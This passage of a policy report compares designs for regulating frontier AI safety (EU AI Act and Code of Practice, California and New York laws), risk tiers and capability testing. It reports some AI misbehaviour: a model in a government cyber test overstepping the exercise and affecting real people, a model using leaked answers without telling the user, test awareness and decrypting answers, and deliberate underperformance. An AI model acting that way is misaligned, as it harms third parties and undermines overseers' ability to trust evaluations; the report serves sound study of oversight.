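The question currently affects Meta, which released a model called Muse Wonder in October 2026 and described it as equal to ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, Meta will very probably have to satisfy Article 55 whether or not it publishes the weights, and without being able to rely on the Code.

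### The company's own framework: California and New York

Before California adopted its present law, the legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but it did not become law. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down completely, and take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Because of the duty to take reasonable care, a developer could have broken the law even while following its protocol, if the protocol was too weak.

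Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Other opponents feared that developers would stop publishing weights if a court could later find that they had not taken reasonable care. Newsom then appointed a group of experts, whose 2025 report emphasized transparency, and SB 53 followed that September.

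SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care. A large developer must instead publish a framework that describes, among other things:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- how it chooses mitigations, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use;
- how it takes account of national and international standards;
- how it protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents;
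- how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model.

The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

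New York took a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

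Under both laws, the outcome of the bioweapon case depends on what the provider had promised. If its framework said that it would test models with search tools, the breach is obvious, and a state lawyer can prove it without having to establish what good testing requires. If the framework promised "appropriate evaluations", the provider has probably complied. A cautious company lawyer will therefore recommend the vaguer wording. The rule on misleading statements reduces this problem somewhat, because a company that knew its quiz was weak could not safely describe the result as strong evidence of safety.

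A company can also lower its standard if it does so publicly. Defenders of this approach say its purpose is to make companies' standards public. Legislators did not know in 2025 which thresholds were right, and published frameworks let researchers, customers and later legislatures compare the companies and copy the best ideas. This is a reasonable argument for a first law, but it weakens each year that the law goes without a minimum standard.

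A published framework still carries more legal weight than a pledge. In September 2026, six companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Under the White House's self-regulatory approach, a company that breaks the pledge risks mainly embarrassment, whereas California's Attorney General can take action against a company that breaks the framework it published under state law.

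### Approval before release

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed the strictest design, based on the US Food and Drug Administration. A drug company has to persuade the agency that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the institute wanted developers of foundation models to bear a similar burden of proof. Outside assessors would examine the evidence before a model entered the market, and scrutiny would continue afterwards. Industry fees would help pay for this oversight.

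This design would prevent the bioweapon case if the assessor was competent, because the assessor would reject the 200 questions as inadequate and require the provider to do better. There would also be little to argue about in court, because selling a model without approval is an obvious breach.

The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug trial tests one substance for one condition in a defined group of patients, and the agency knows roughly what a good result looks like. A foundation model has no single use, and its provider may change it every few weeks, so lawmakers would have to specify which changes need a new approval. Approval at market entry also comes too late to prevent harm during development. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an evaluation, when the provider would not yet have needed approval to sell the model.

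Limited certification capacity may be the biggest practical obstacle. The EU requires outside certification for many medical devices, and in 2023 it had to postpone deadlines under its new rules by several years, partly because the certification bodies could not keep up with the work. That happened even though medical devices had a long-established certification industry, while AI evaluation had almost none in 2023, as Microsoft pointed out. An inexperienced assessor might also approve an inadequate test such as the quiz.

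### How the four designs compare

| Design | Does it keep up with the science? | How easily can a regulator prove a breach? | Can a company set itself an easy standard? | What does it cost a small firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open goal (Article 28b) | Yes, without new wording | With difficulty, unless the failure is gross | Yes, by choosing a weak method | A lot, and unpredictably, since there was no size limit |
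| Goal with a code (Article 55 and the Code) | Mostly, though the Code can lag | Fairly easily where the Code is specific | Less easily, since it must justify departures | A lot if its model crosses the compute threshold, otherwise little |
| Own framework (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Only if the company updates it | Easily if the promise was specific | Yes, in public | Little, because the framework duty starts at $500 million in revenue |
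| Prior approval (Ada Lovelace Institute) | Only if the assessor does | Very easily | No, unless the assessor is weak | Potentially the most, in fees and in waiting |

The burden on small firms, shown in the last column, depends less on the design of the duty than it appears to. Article 28b would have been hard on small firms because it covered every foundation model, and a compute or revenue threshold would have removed most of that burden. Prior approval is the exception, because a large company can wait three months for an assessor but a start-up with six months of money left may not survive the delay.

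Of the four, a binding goal with a code seems the best choice for now. The code gives the regulator something definite to check, and the goal still binds a company that refuses to sign. The main weakness is that the code may be slow to change. The European Commission has promised to review it at least every two years, so the July 2025 text could go unreviewed until July 2027, and signatories would then have to decide whether to sign the new version. Prior approval would be safer if enough good assessors existed.

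The European and American designs can also reinforce each other. A company that signs the Code has to write a detailed framework for the AI Office. If it publishes the same document in California, its European commitments become promises that the state's Attorney General can enforce. But companies do not have to use one document for both, and a company that has not signed the Code can write its Californian framework as loosely as the statute allows.

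## Naming the risks and setting the limit of acceptable risk

Under every design except prior approval, the provider decides much of what it will look for and how much risk is too much. Commitments 2 to 4 of the Code of Practice set out a procedure for both decisions, which signatories must complete in full at least once before putting a model on the market. But each signatory draws up most of its own list of risks and sets its own limits.

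### Drawing up the list

A signatory starts with a broad list of candidate risks, which fall under five headings in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. The signatory also has to consider past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office.

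The company then narrows the list using the AI Act's three conditions for systemic risk, one of which is that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Other features also count towards keeping a risk on the list, for example if the harm would be fast or hard to reverse, or if a few people could hurt many. The company also considers whether the risk would come from the model's abilities, its tendencies or its surroundings, such as the tools it can use.

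Every signatory must assess four risks whatever the narrowing produces:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
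- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control also appear in the American definition of catastrophic risk. Manipulation doesn't.

### From a scenario to an estimate

For each risk on the final list, the company writes scenarios and traces the path from the model to the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a criminal gang with moderate resources that attacks small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang uses AI to collect email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing messages. Each step now takes less time and skill, so the gang attacks more firms and succeeds more often.

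The next step is to estimate probability and severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the model such gangs make 200 attempts a year, 10% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim €500,000. The yearly loss is €10 million. If the model raises attempts to 300 and the success rate to 15%, the loss becomes 300 × 0.15 × €500,000 = €22.5 million, so the model adds €12.5 million.

Testing the model alone can't supply all of those figures, so the company also needs what the Code calls model-independent information, such as incident records, forecasts, expert interviews and a survey of what rival models can already do. Under the Code, a signatory can express its estimate as a word such as "moderate", a cell in a grid of likelihood and impact, or a range of percentages and euros.

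### Tiers and safety margins

The company then compares the result with a limit it has set in advance. For each of the four compulsory risks, that limit must consist of risk tiers. The company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, although it may add other measures such as tendencies or risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached, which gives it some warning to prepare mitigations.

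METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives examples of risk tiers. A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The weapons tier covers expert guidance that would significantly help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. Since nobody can safely test that outcome, the template presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does as well on biology benchmarks as three 2025 models whose developers had already taken precautions.

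A tier needs a safety margin because the measured score may be too low, or may soon be out of date. Here is an invented example. A company sets its cyber tier at a score of 60, and its new model scores 45. The measurement error is 8 points, so the true score could be as high as 53. The company also expects better tools to add 10 points within the year:

45 + 8 + 10 = 63

The model fails even though its raw score is 15 points below the limit. The company must treat it as having reached the tier and apply the mitigations that the tier requires.

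The company could reasonably ask for a shorter clearance instead. The model is 7 points under the limit today, so if the 10 points arrive evenly over the year, it will reach the limit in a little over eight months. A promise to test again after six months would therefore keep it under the limit. A less careful company could also stay under the limit by assuming that tools will add only 6 points, for a total of 59. Signatories have to allow for weak tests, later improvements and bypassed safeguards, but the Code gives no figure for any of them.

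Even a company that wants to choose an honest figure will find it difficult. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review of its compliance, published in the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies applying capability thresholds often leave out safety margins.

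A company can also treat a model as having reached a risk tier unless it can rule that out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-upcoming model, had reached the company's highest cyber tier. This approach works like a safety margin without a number. Its weakness is that the result depends on how hard the company tries to rule the tier out and how much doubt it will tolerate.

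### Limits on capability and limits on risk

Older industries usually limit the risk itself. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues contrast these figures with the limits AI companies set, which are mostly on capability as a stand-in for risk.

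A capability limit is appealing mainly because a company can test whether a model exceeds it before anyone gets hurt. It is also harder to argue away, because a company that wants to release a model can always find a reason why criminals probably won't use it.

But the same capability can be more or less dangerous depending on circumstances outside the model. A model with a score of 60 becomes less dangerous if hospitals fix the weaknesses that ransomware gangs exploit, and a model with a score of 50 becomes more dangerous if a new terrorist group starts recruiting biologists. There is also no clear reason to set a capability tier at 60 rather than 70 unless somebody has worked out how much harm to expect at each level.

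Most companies still avoid putting a probability on the harm, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose that between 10 and 1,000 people a year would try to make a biological weapon, and that a model raises each person's chance of success by between 0.01 and 1 percentage point. These ranges are invented, but experts could easily disagree by as much. The model would then cause between 0.001 and 10 additional successful attacks a year, or between one every thousand years and almost one a month. An average of the two would look precise but mean very little. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty in this way, especially when people use them to compare very different risks. Companies probably have a legal motive too, since one that published a "tolerable" number of deaths could expect opponents to cite it in court.

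A company that refuses to give a number still has to accept some level of risk, but outsiders cannot tell what it is. The METR template cites one proposed limit, a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Many people would find 10% far too high, but they can object to it only because somebody wrote it down.

It seems most sensible to use a capability tier as the working limit and support it with a published estimate of the harm it is meant to prevent, giving wide ranges where the evidence is thin. The Code already requires part of this, since signatories must justify how their tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It does not prescribe how to combine a cyber risk measured in euros with a weapons risk measured in lives. However, each risk must be acceptable by itself, so a model that fails on one risk is unacceptable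 even if its overall risk is acceptable.

### Who should choose the level

Under the Code and the American laws, the company chooses the limit of acceptable risk. It knows the model best, and in a young field it may be the only party able to define a risk tier that testers can use. But it also profits from a generous limit. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers must show that their aircraft meet it.

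Companies' risk thresholds differ widely from each other and from the law. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while California's law starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet California's and xAI's thresholds but not OpenAI's. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the tier for novel chemical and biological weapons covers events at least as bad as COVID-19. The company addresses the lower statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents.

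Competition is another reason not to let companies set the limit themselves. Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what rivals did, arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now thinks third parties should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic has an obvious interest in justifying why it cannot bind itself, but its argument is limited but sound, and it supports a common limit that rivals cannot undercut.

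Without a limit of acceptable risk, developers tend to measure their risk against each other's. A developer may reason that its model adds little risk beyond what a competitor's model already poses. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small, yet the total risk has risen by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

The case for involving the public is that the limit is partly a value judgement. A biologist can estimate how likely an attack is, but has no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a useful product. Some researchers have proposed panels that include members of the public. A panel would struggle to write a cyber tier, but it could instead advise a regulator on how much harm is tolerable. The regulator could then set that level for all companies, and each company could translate it into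 capabilities for outsiders to check. The translation would be the hard part, because regulators do not yet have a reliable way to convert a test score into expected harm.

### What companies had promised by December 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

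Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best company | Score if a company copied every best promise |
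|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Mitigating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Even the best companies do poorly at analysing risks and setting limits, which suggests that no company in the industry has a good method for others to copy. Good governance practices do exist, but most companies haven't adopted them.

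Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has named yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none combined a severity with a probability. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. The blogger thezvi had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, saying that it applied only to specific, measurable threats that met a list of conditions and so would not count a danger nobody had described in advance.

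The scores measure what companies promised in their frameworks rather than what they did, so a careful company with a vague document scores badly. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its framework, which may have affected G42's third-place ranking. The criteria overlap with the Code but were not written to test compliance with it, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it met a third of its legal duties. The finding about tolerances is the most convincing, since anyone can check whether a document contains a severity and a probability.

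### Tiers that companies moved or dropped

A risk limit set in advance is useful only if it doesn't change when a model gets close to it. Several companies have changed their limits since first setting them.

| Company and date of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Four levels, with persuasion among the risks covered | Two levels, High and Critical, with persuasion outside the framework |
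| xAI, August 2025 | A draft with specific capability thresholds | A final version without them |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks; AI research sped up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | One cyber threshold; AI research "substantially" faster than historical rates |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Full automation of entry-level AI research | Replacement of its whole research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress |

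The change at xAI is the most troubling. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose scores on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the company's draft framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework appeared the next month without those thresholds. A company that wanted to avoid its own limit would have done the same thing, but this does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

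Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped its "low" and "medium" risk levels. This mattered less than other parts of the revision, because those levels had required little of the company. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above medium risk, according to Fortune (2025), but the revision allowed it to release high-risk models with suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, noted that the company had not yet specified them.

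OpenAI moved its handling of persuasion to its usage rules, model behaviour guidelines and misuse investigations. Three months later, the final Code made harmful manipulation one of the four compulsory risks. As a signatory, OpenAI therefore needs a measurable manipulation tier in whatever framework it gives the AI Office, even if its public framework has none.

Anthropic's changes are harder to judge. Its original policy set a series of safety levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the tier for automating entry-level AI research, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.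 Two weeks later, it published a complete rewrite of the policy.

The current tier is much higher, though part of it is unusually exact. Progress has doubled if one year brings as much as two years would have at the earlier rate. If progress normally multiplies effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled pace multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9). The company must then judge whether automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase, which is again subjective. Anthropic did publish its reasons for the rewrite, and it added a tier for AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work. That tier covers some of the danger that the entry-level tier was meant to cover.

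Companies should be able to correct a badly designed tier. Signatories of the Code must log how and why they change their frameworks, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days. The office can then compare the date of a change with the test results of the next model. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders will often have to guess why a framework changed.

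### Whether social harms should be compulsory

The Code lists discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms to fundamental rights as candidate risks, but not among the four compulsory ones. A signatory has to consider them, but if it concludes that none is a systemic risk from its model, it does not have to assess them further.

The strongest legal argument for requiring providers to assess risks to fundamental rights is that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions those rights. Harms to these rights also affect people now, and no single customer of a biased model would see the whole pattern. If companies choose which risks to assess, they have an incentive to leave some out, because a shorter list means less work. Only three of the 12 companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored above 10% on explaining why they had left risks out.

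Opponents rely on the definition's condition about advanced capabilities, which they say discrimination doesn't meet because weak models discriminate too. EU law already deals with discrimination and data protection, and the AI Act has separate rules for hiring tools. Opponents also worry that a long compulsory list would take staff away from work on the few risks that could kill thousands of people.

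The other main objection is about measurement. Ziosi and colleagues consider capability limits poorly suited to rights, because testing a model's performance does not by itself reveal harms to rights. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and similar harms, while others doubt that these harms can be expressed in terms of risk management at all. A tier for discrimination would also imply that some amount of it is acceptable, which is awkward for a company to write down and for a regulator to approve.

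The difficulty of measuring risks to rights cannot fully explain why they were left off the compulsory list, because manipulation is on that list and is nearly as hard to measure. METR's template has sample tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the tier for manipulation is blank for the company to fill in.

The argument about advanced capabilities is better, but it covers only some of the harms. It fits a biased hiring tool well, but not a model that can read millions of private messages and pick out a government's critics, since that harm grows with the model's ability. The Code itself lists capabilities that could cause serious and lasting violations of rights as a source of systemic risk. A reasonable compromise would put rights harms on the compulsory list where they grow with capability and leave the rest to the rules on particular uses. At present, signatories may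 use something other than a measurable tier only for risks outside that list, so the drafters would also have to add an exception for rights harms. Otherwise, companies would have to invent a score for them.

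## Testing a model so that a reassuring result can be trusted

A provider that has set a risk tier needs a test score to compare with it. A high score is fairly easy to believe, since a model rarely breaks into a network by luck. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but the model may also have refused the task, run out of time, lacked a tool, hit a bug in the test software or held back on purpose. A good test rules out as many of these other explanations as it can.

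### From a scenario to a score

Testers begin with one of the provider's risk scenarios. Suppose the provider worries that somebody with an undergraduate science degree could use its model to build a dangerous virus from a published genetic sequence. Biologists divide the project into steps, such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, and estimate where a beginner would get stuck. The testers then write tasks about those steps. Building the dangerous virus as a test would be unsafe, so the tasks are substitutes, such as questions about failed experiments or laboratory work with a harmless virus.

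The testers also give the tasks to people, because a score means little without a human baseline. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards, for vetted customers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests, Mythos 5.1 outscored human experts on a set of virology questions with images, though its score of 0.58 might seem mediocre without the experts' average of 0.221 for comparison.

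The next step is elicitation, in which the testers choose which version of the model to test, write its instructions and decide what tools and how much time it gets. Because refusals would have lowered the scores, Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but marking a long plan takes an expert, or another AI model with a marking guide. Poor marking can make the results of a well-chosen task unreliable. For example, one of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic admits that the marking may reject designs that could work and accept others that would never produce a working virus, and it plans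 to drop the test.

Finally, the testers compare the scores with levels they chose beforehand. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic counted any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic concluded that the model might have reached the company's tier for help with known weapons, and applied the safeguards for that tier. None of these scores showed that a person using the model could make anything in a laboratory.

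### Questions, agents, experts and novices

Question sets are the easiest tests to run. A provider can run thousands of questions overnight and compare the results with those of earlier models. Question sets measure knowledge well, but laboratory work also depends on skills that no written answer can demonstrate, such as keeping a cell culture free of contamination.

In an agent task, the model works through many steps with software tools. These tasks are most realistic for hacking, because the model can take the same steps as a real intruder. This realism can also make the test dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the internet connected, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people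 and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer connects its cyber tests to the internet as standard. Testing without a connection is safer, but it can fail to show what the model would do with one.

Adversarial testing lets people follow up on whatever looks worrying, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a question set. Anthropic's experts noticed that Mythos 5.1 gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and that users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors. This matters in a scenario about beginners, who would build on the errors. But a handful of experts can't supply a reliable rate. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much the model helped, two chemists rated it as equivalent to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

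Only a trial with people can directly show how much a model helps them. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare the results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, using biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

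Laboratory trials are rarer, and most have been small pilots, such as the one in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far, which had a very different result from the computer study. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%).

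The models helped in smaller ways. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they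 estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and the paper came out six months after it ended. No provider could run a trial like this for every release. It is probably most useful for showing how much written tests overstate practical help, so that testers can better interpret those cheaper tests. Testers would have to repeat the trial every year or two, since a newer model might give the correct DNA sequence.

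### What Appendix 3 of the Code requires

Signatories of the Code may choose any suitable test methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy, but the tests must be at least state of the art and include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Appendix 3 sets the quality standard. Each test in a full risk assessment must have three properties:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as the testers ran it. They can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the model did not train on the answers.
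- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. The testers might document how the test environment differs from the real one.
- Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A test can be accurate and reproducible without showing what would happen in the real world. A quiz about viruses, for example, might give the same accurate score every time but reveal little about what a beginner could do in a laboratory. Others need the questions to reproduce a test, but publishing them lets them leak into training data. The Code allows a provider to give its materials securely to the AI Office instead.

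To elicit a model's capabilities, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, such as better instructions, more computing time, tools and fine-tuning. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the likely misusers in the risk scenario and the tools that the model's real users will have. If the scenario involves a professional hacking group, typing one question into a chat window is not enough. Testers should probably also fine-tune an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can do the same.

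This gives the scenario a lot of influence over the test. A company whose scenarios cover only lone beginners can argue that fairly simple elicitation methods are enough to match what those misusers could do. The separate requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation limits that argument, but a regulator should still check the scenarios before looking at the scores.

The people who run the tests need technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for. As evidence of either, the Code suggests a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised test method, or three years' work in the field. The team must also get enough computing power, information about the model and earlier results, suitable access to the model, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

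The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most risks and methods. This includes designing or adapting the tests, fixing them, running them and analysing the results. Twenty days would not be enough for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which took 39 four-hour sessions.

In practice, testers sometimes get less than 20 days. When METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, Anthropic gave it access for 10 business days. METR called its assessment preliminary, because it ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including scores on 212 benchmarks. This doesn't prove a breach of the Code, since the 20 days are an example and Anthropic's staff did most of the testing. But a short test leaves testers little time to find out why a model failed.

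### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model attempts a hacking task 60 times and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be almost 5%. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Statisticians usually look for the highest *p* at which that chance is still 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which gives 5% for 60 trials without a success and 1% for 300.

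Even a 1% chance of success per attempt can be too high when an attacker can keep trying. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows how many clean trials it takes to rule out different levels of risk.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
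|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Few testers could complete 6,000 runs of a task that takes hours. The figures in the last column are realistic for hacking, because software can repeat an attack with little effort and the attacker knows when it has worked. They are less relevant to biology. Somebody with 100 plans for making a virus would need weeks of laboratory work to try each one, and might not be able to tell a plan that nearly worked from one that had no chance. The provider may also notice the repeated requests and close the account. The risk scenario should therefore specify the number of attempts, and the testers should choose their sample size to suit it.

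The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. If testers get 60 results by running ten tasks six times each, a model that lacks the knowledge for a task will probably fail it all six times. In the worst case, the 60 results give no more information than ten, and the highest plausible success rate rises from 5% to 26%. Adding tasks would help much more than adding repeats. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. If the tasks are all much harder than the steps in a real attack, even 6,000 failures prove little about whether the model could carry out those steps.

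### When the score is wrong

A larger sample can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Tests commonly do this because of weak elicitation, which means they fail to bring out everything the model can do. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, as paddo noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards lowered its score even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. An outsider who tested only Fable 5.1, the public version, would have underestimated what a thief could do with the weights. Testing a helpful-only version reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. Anthropic's helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company thought this made no significant difference.

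Readers often can't tell how hard a company tried to draw out a model's capabilities during testing. Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares what eight companies reported about this work, known as elicitation, for models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods, while the entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are marked "Not Mentioned". Those five may have done good work without publishing it, but outsiders can't rely on a low score without knowing how it was obtained. xAI is among the five although it signed the Code's safety chapter.

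Contaminated data usually has the opposite effect, making a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that has seen the answers scores too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test in which the model must find obscure facts online. The answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, and in some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Answers can also leak inside the test environment. When Anthropic left solutions to coding tasks where Mythos 5.1 could find them, the model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

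Leaked test questions can inflate a model's score and lead to false reassurance in two ways. A company that knows its tests have leaked may dismiss a real warning as contamination. If the leaked test measures good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, the model may have learned the expected answers without becoming any safer.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer measure their limits. An outside evaluator then depends more on the company it is supposed to check. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this conclusion partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In its November assessment of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied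 partly on a company questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

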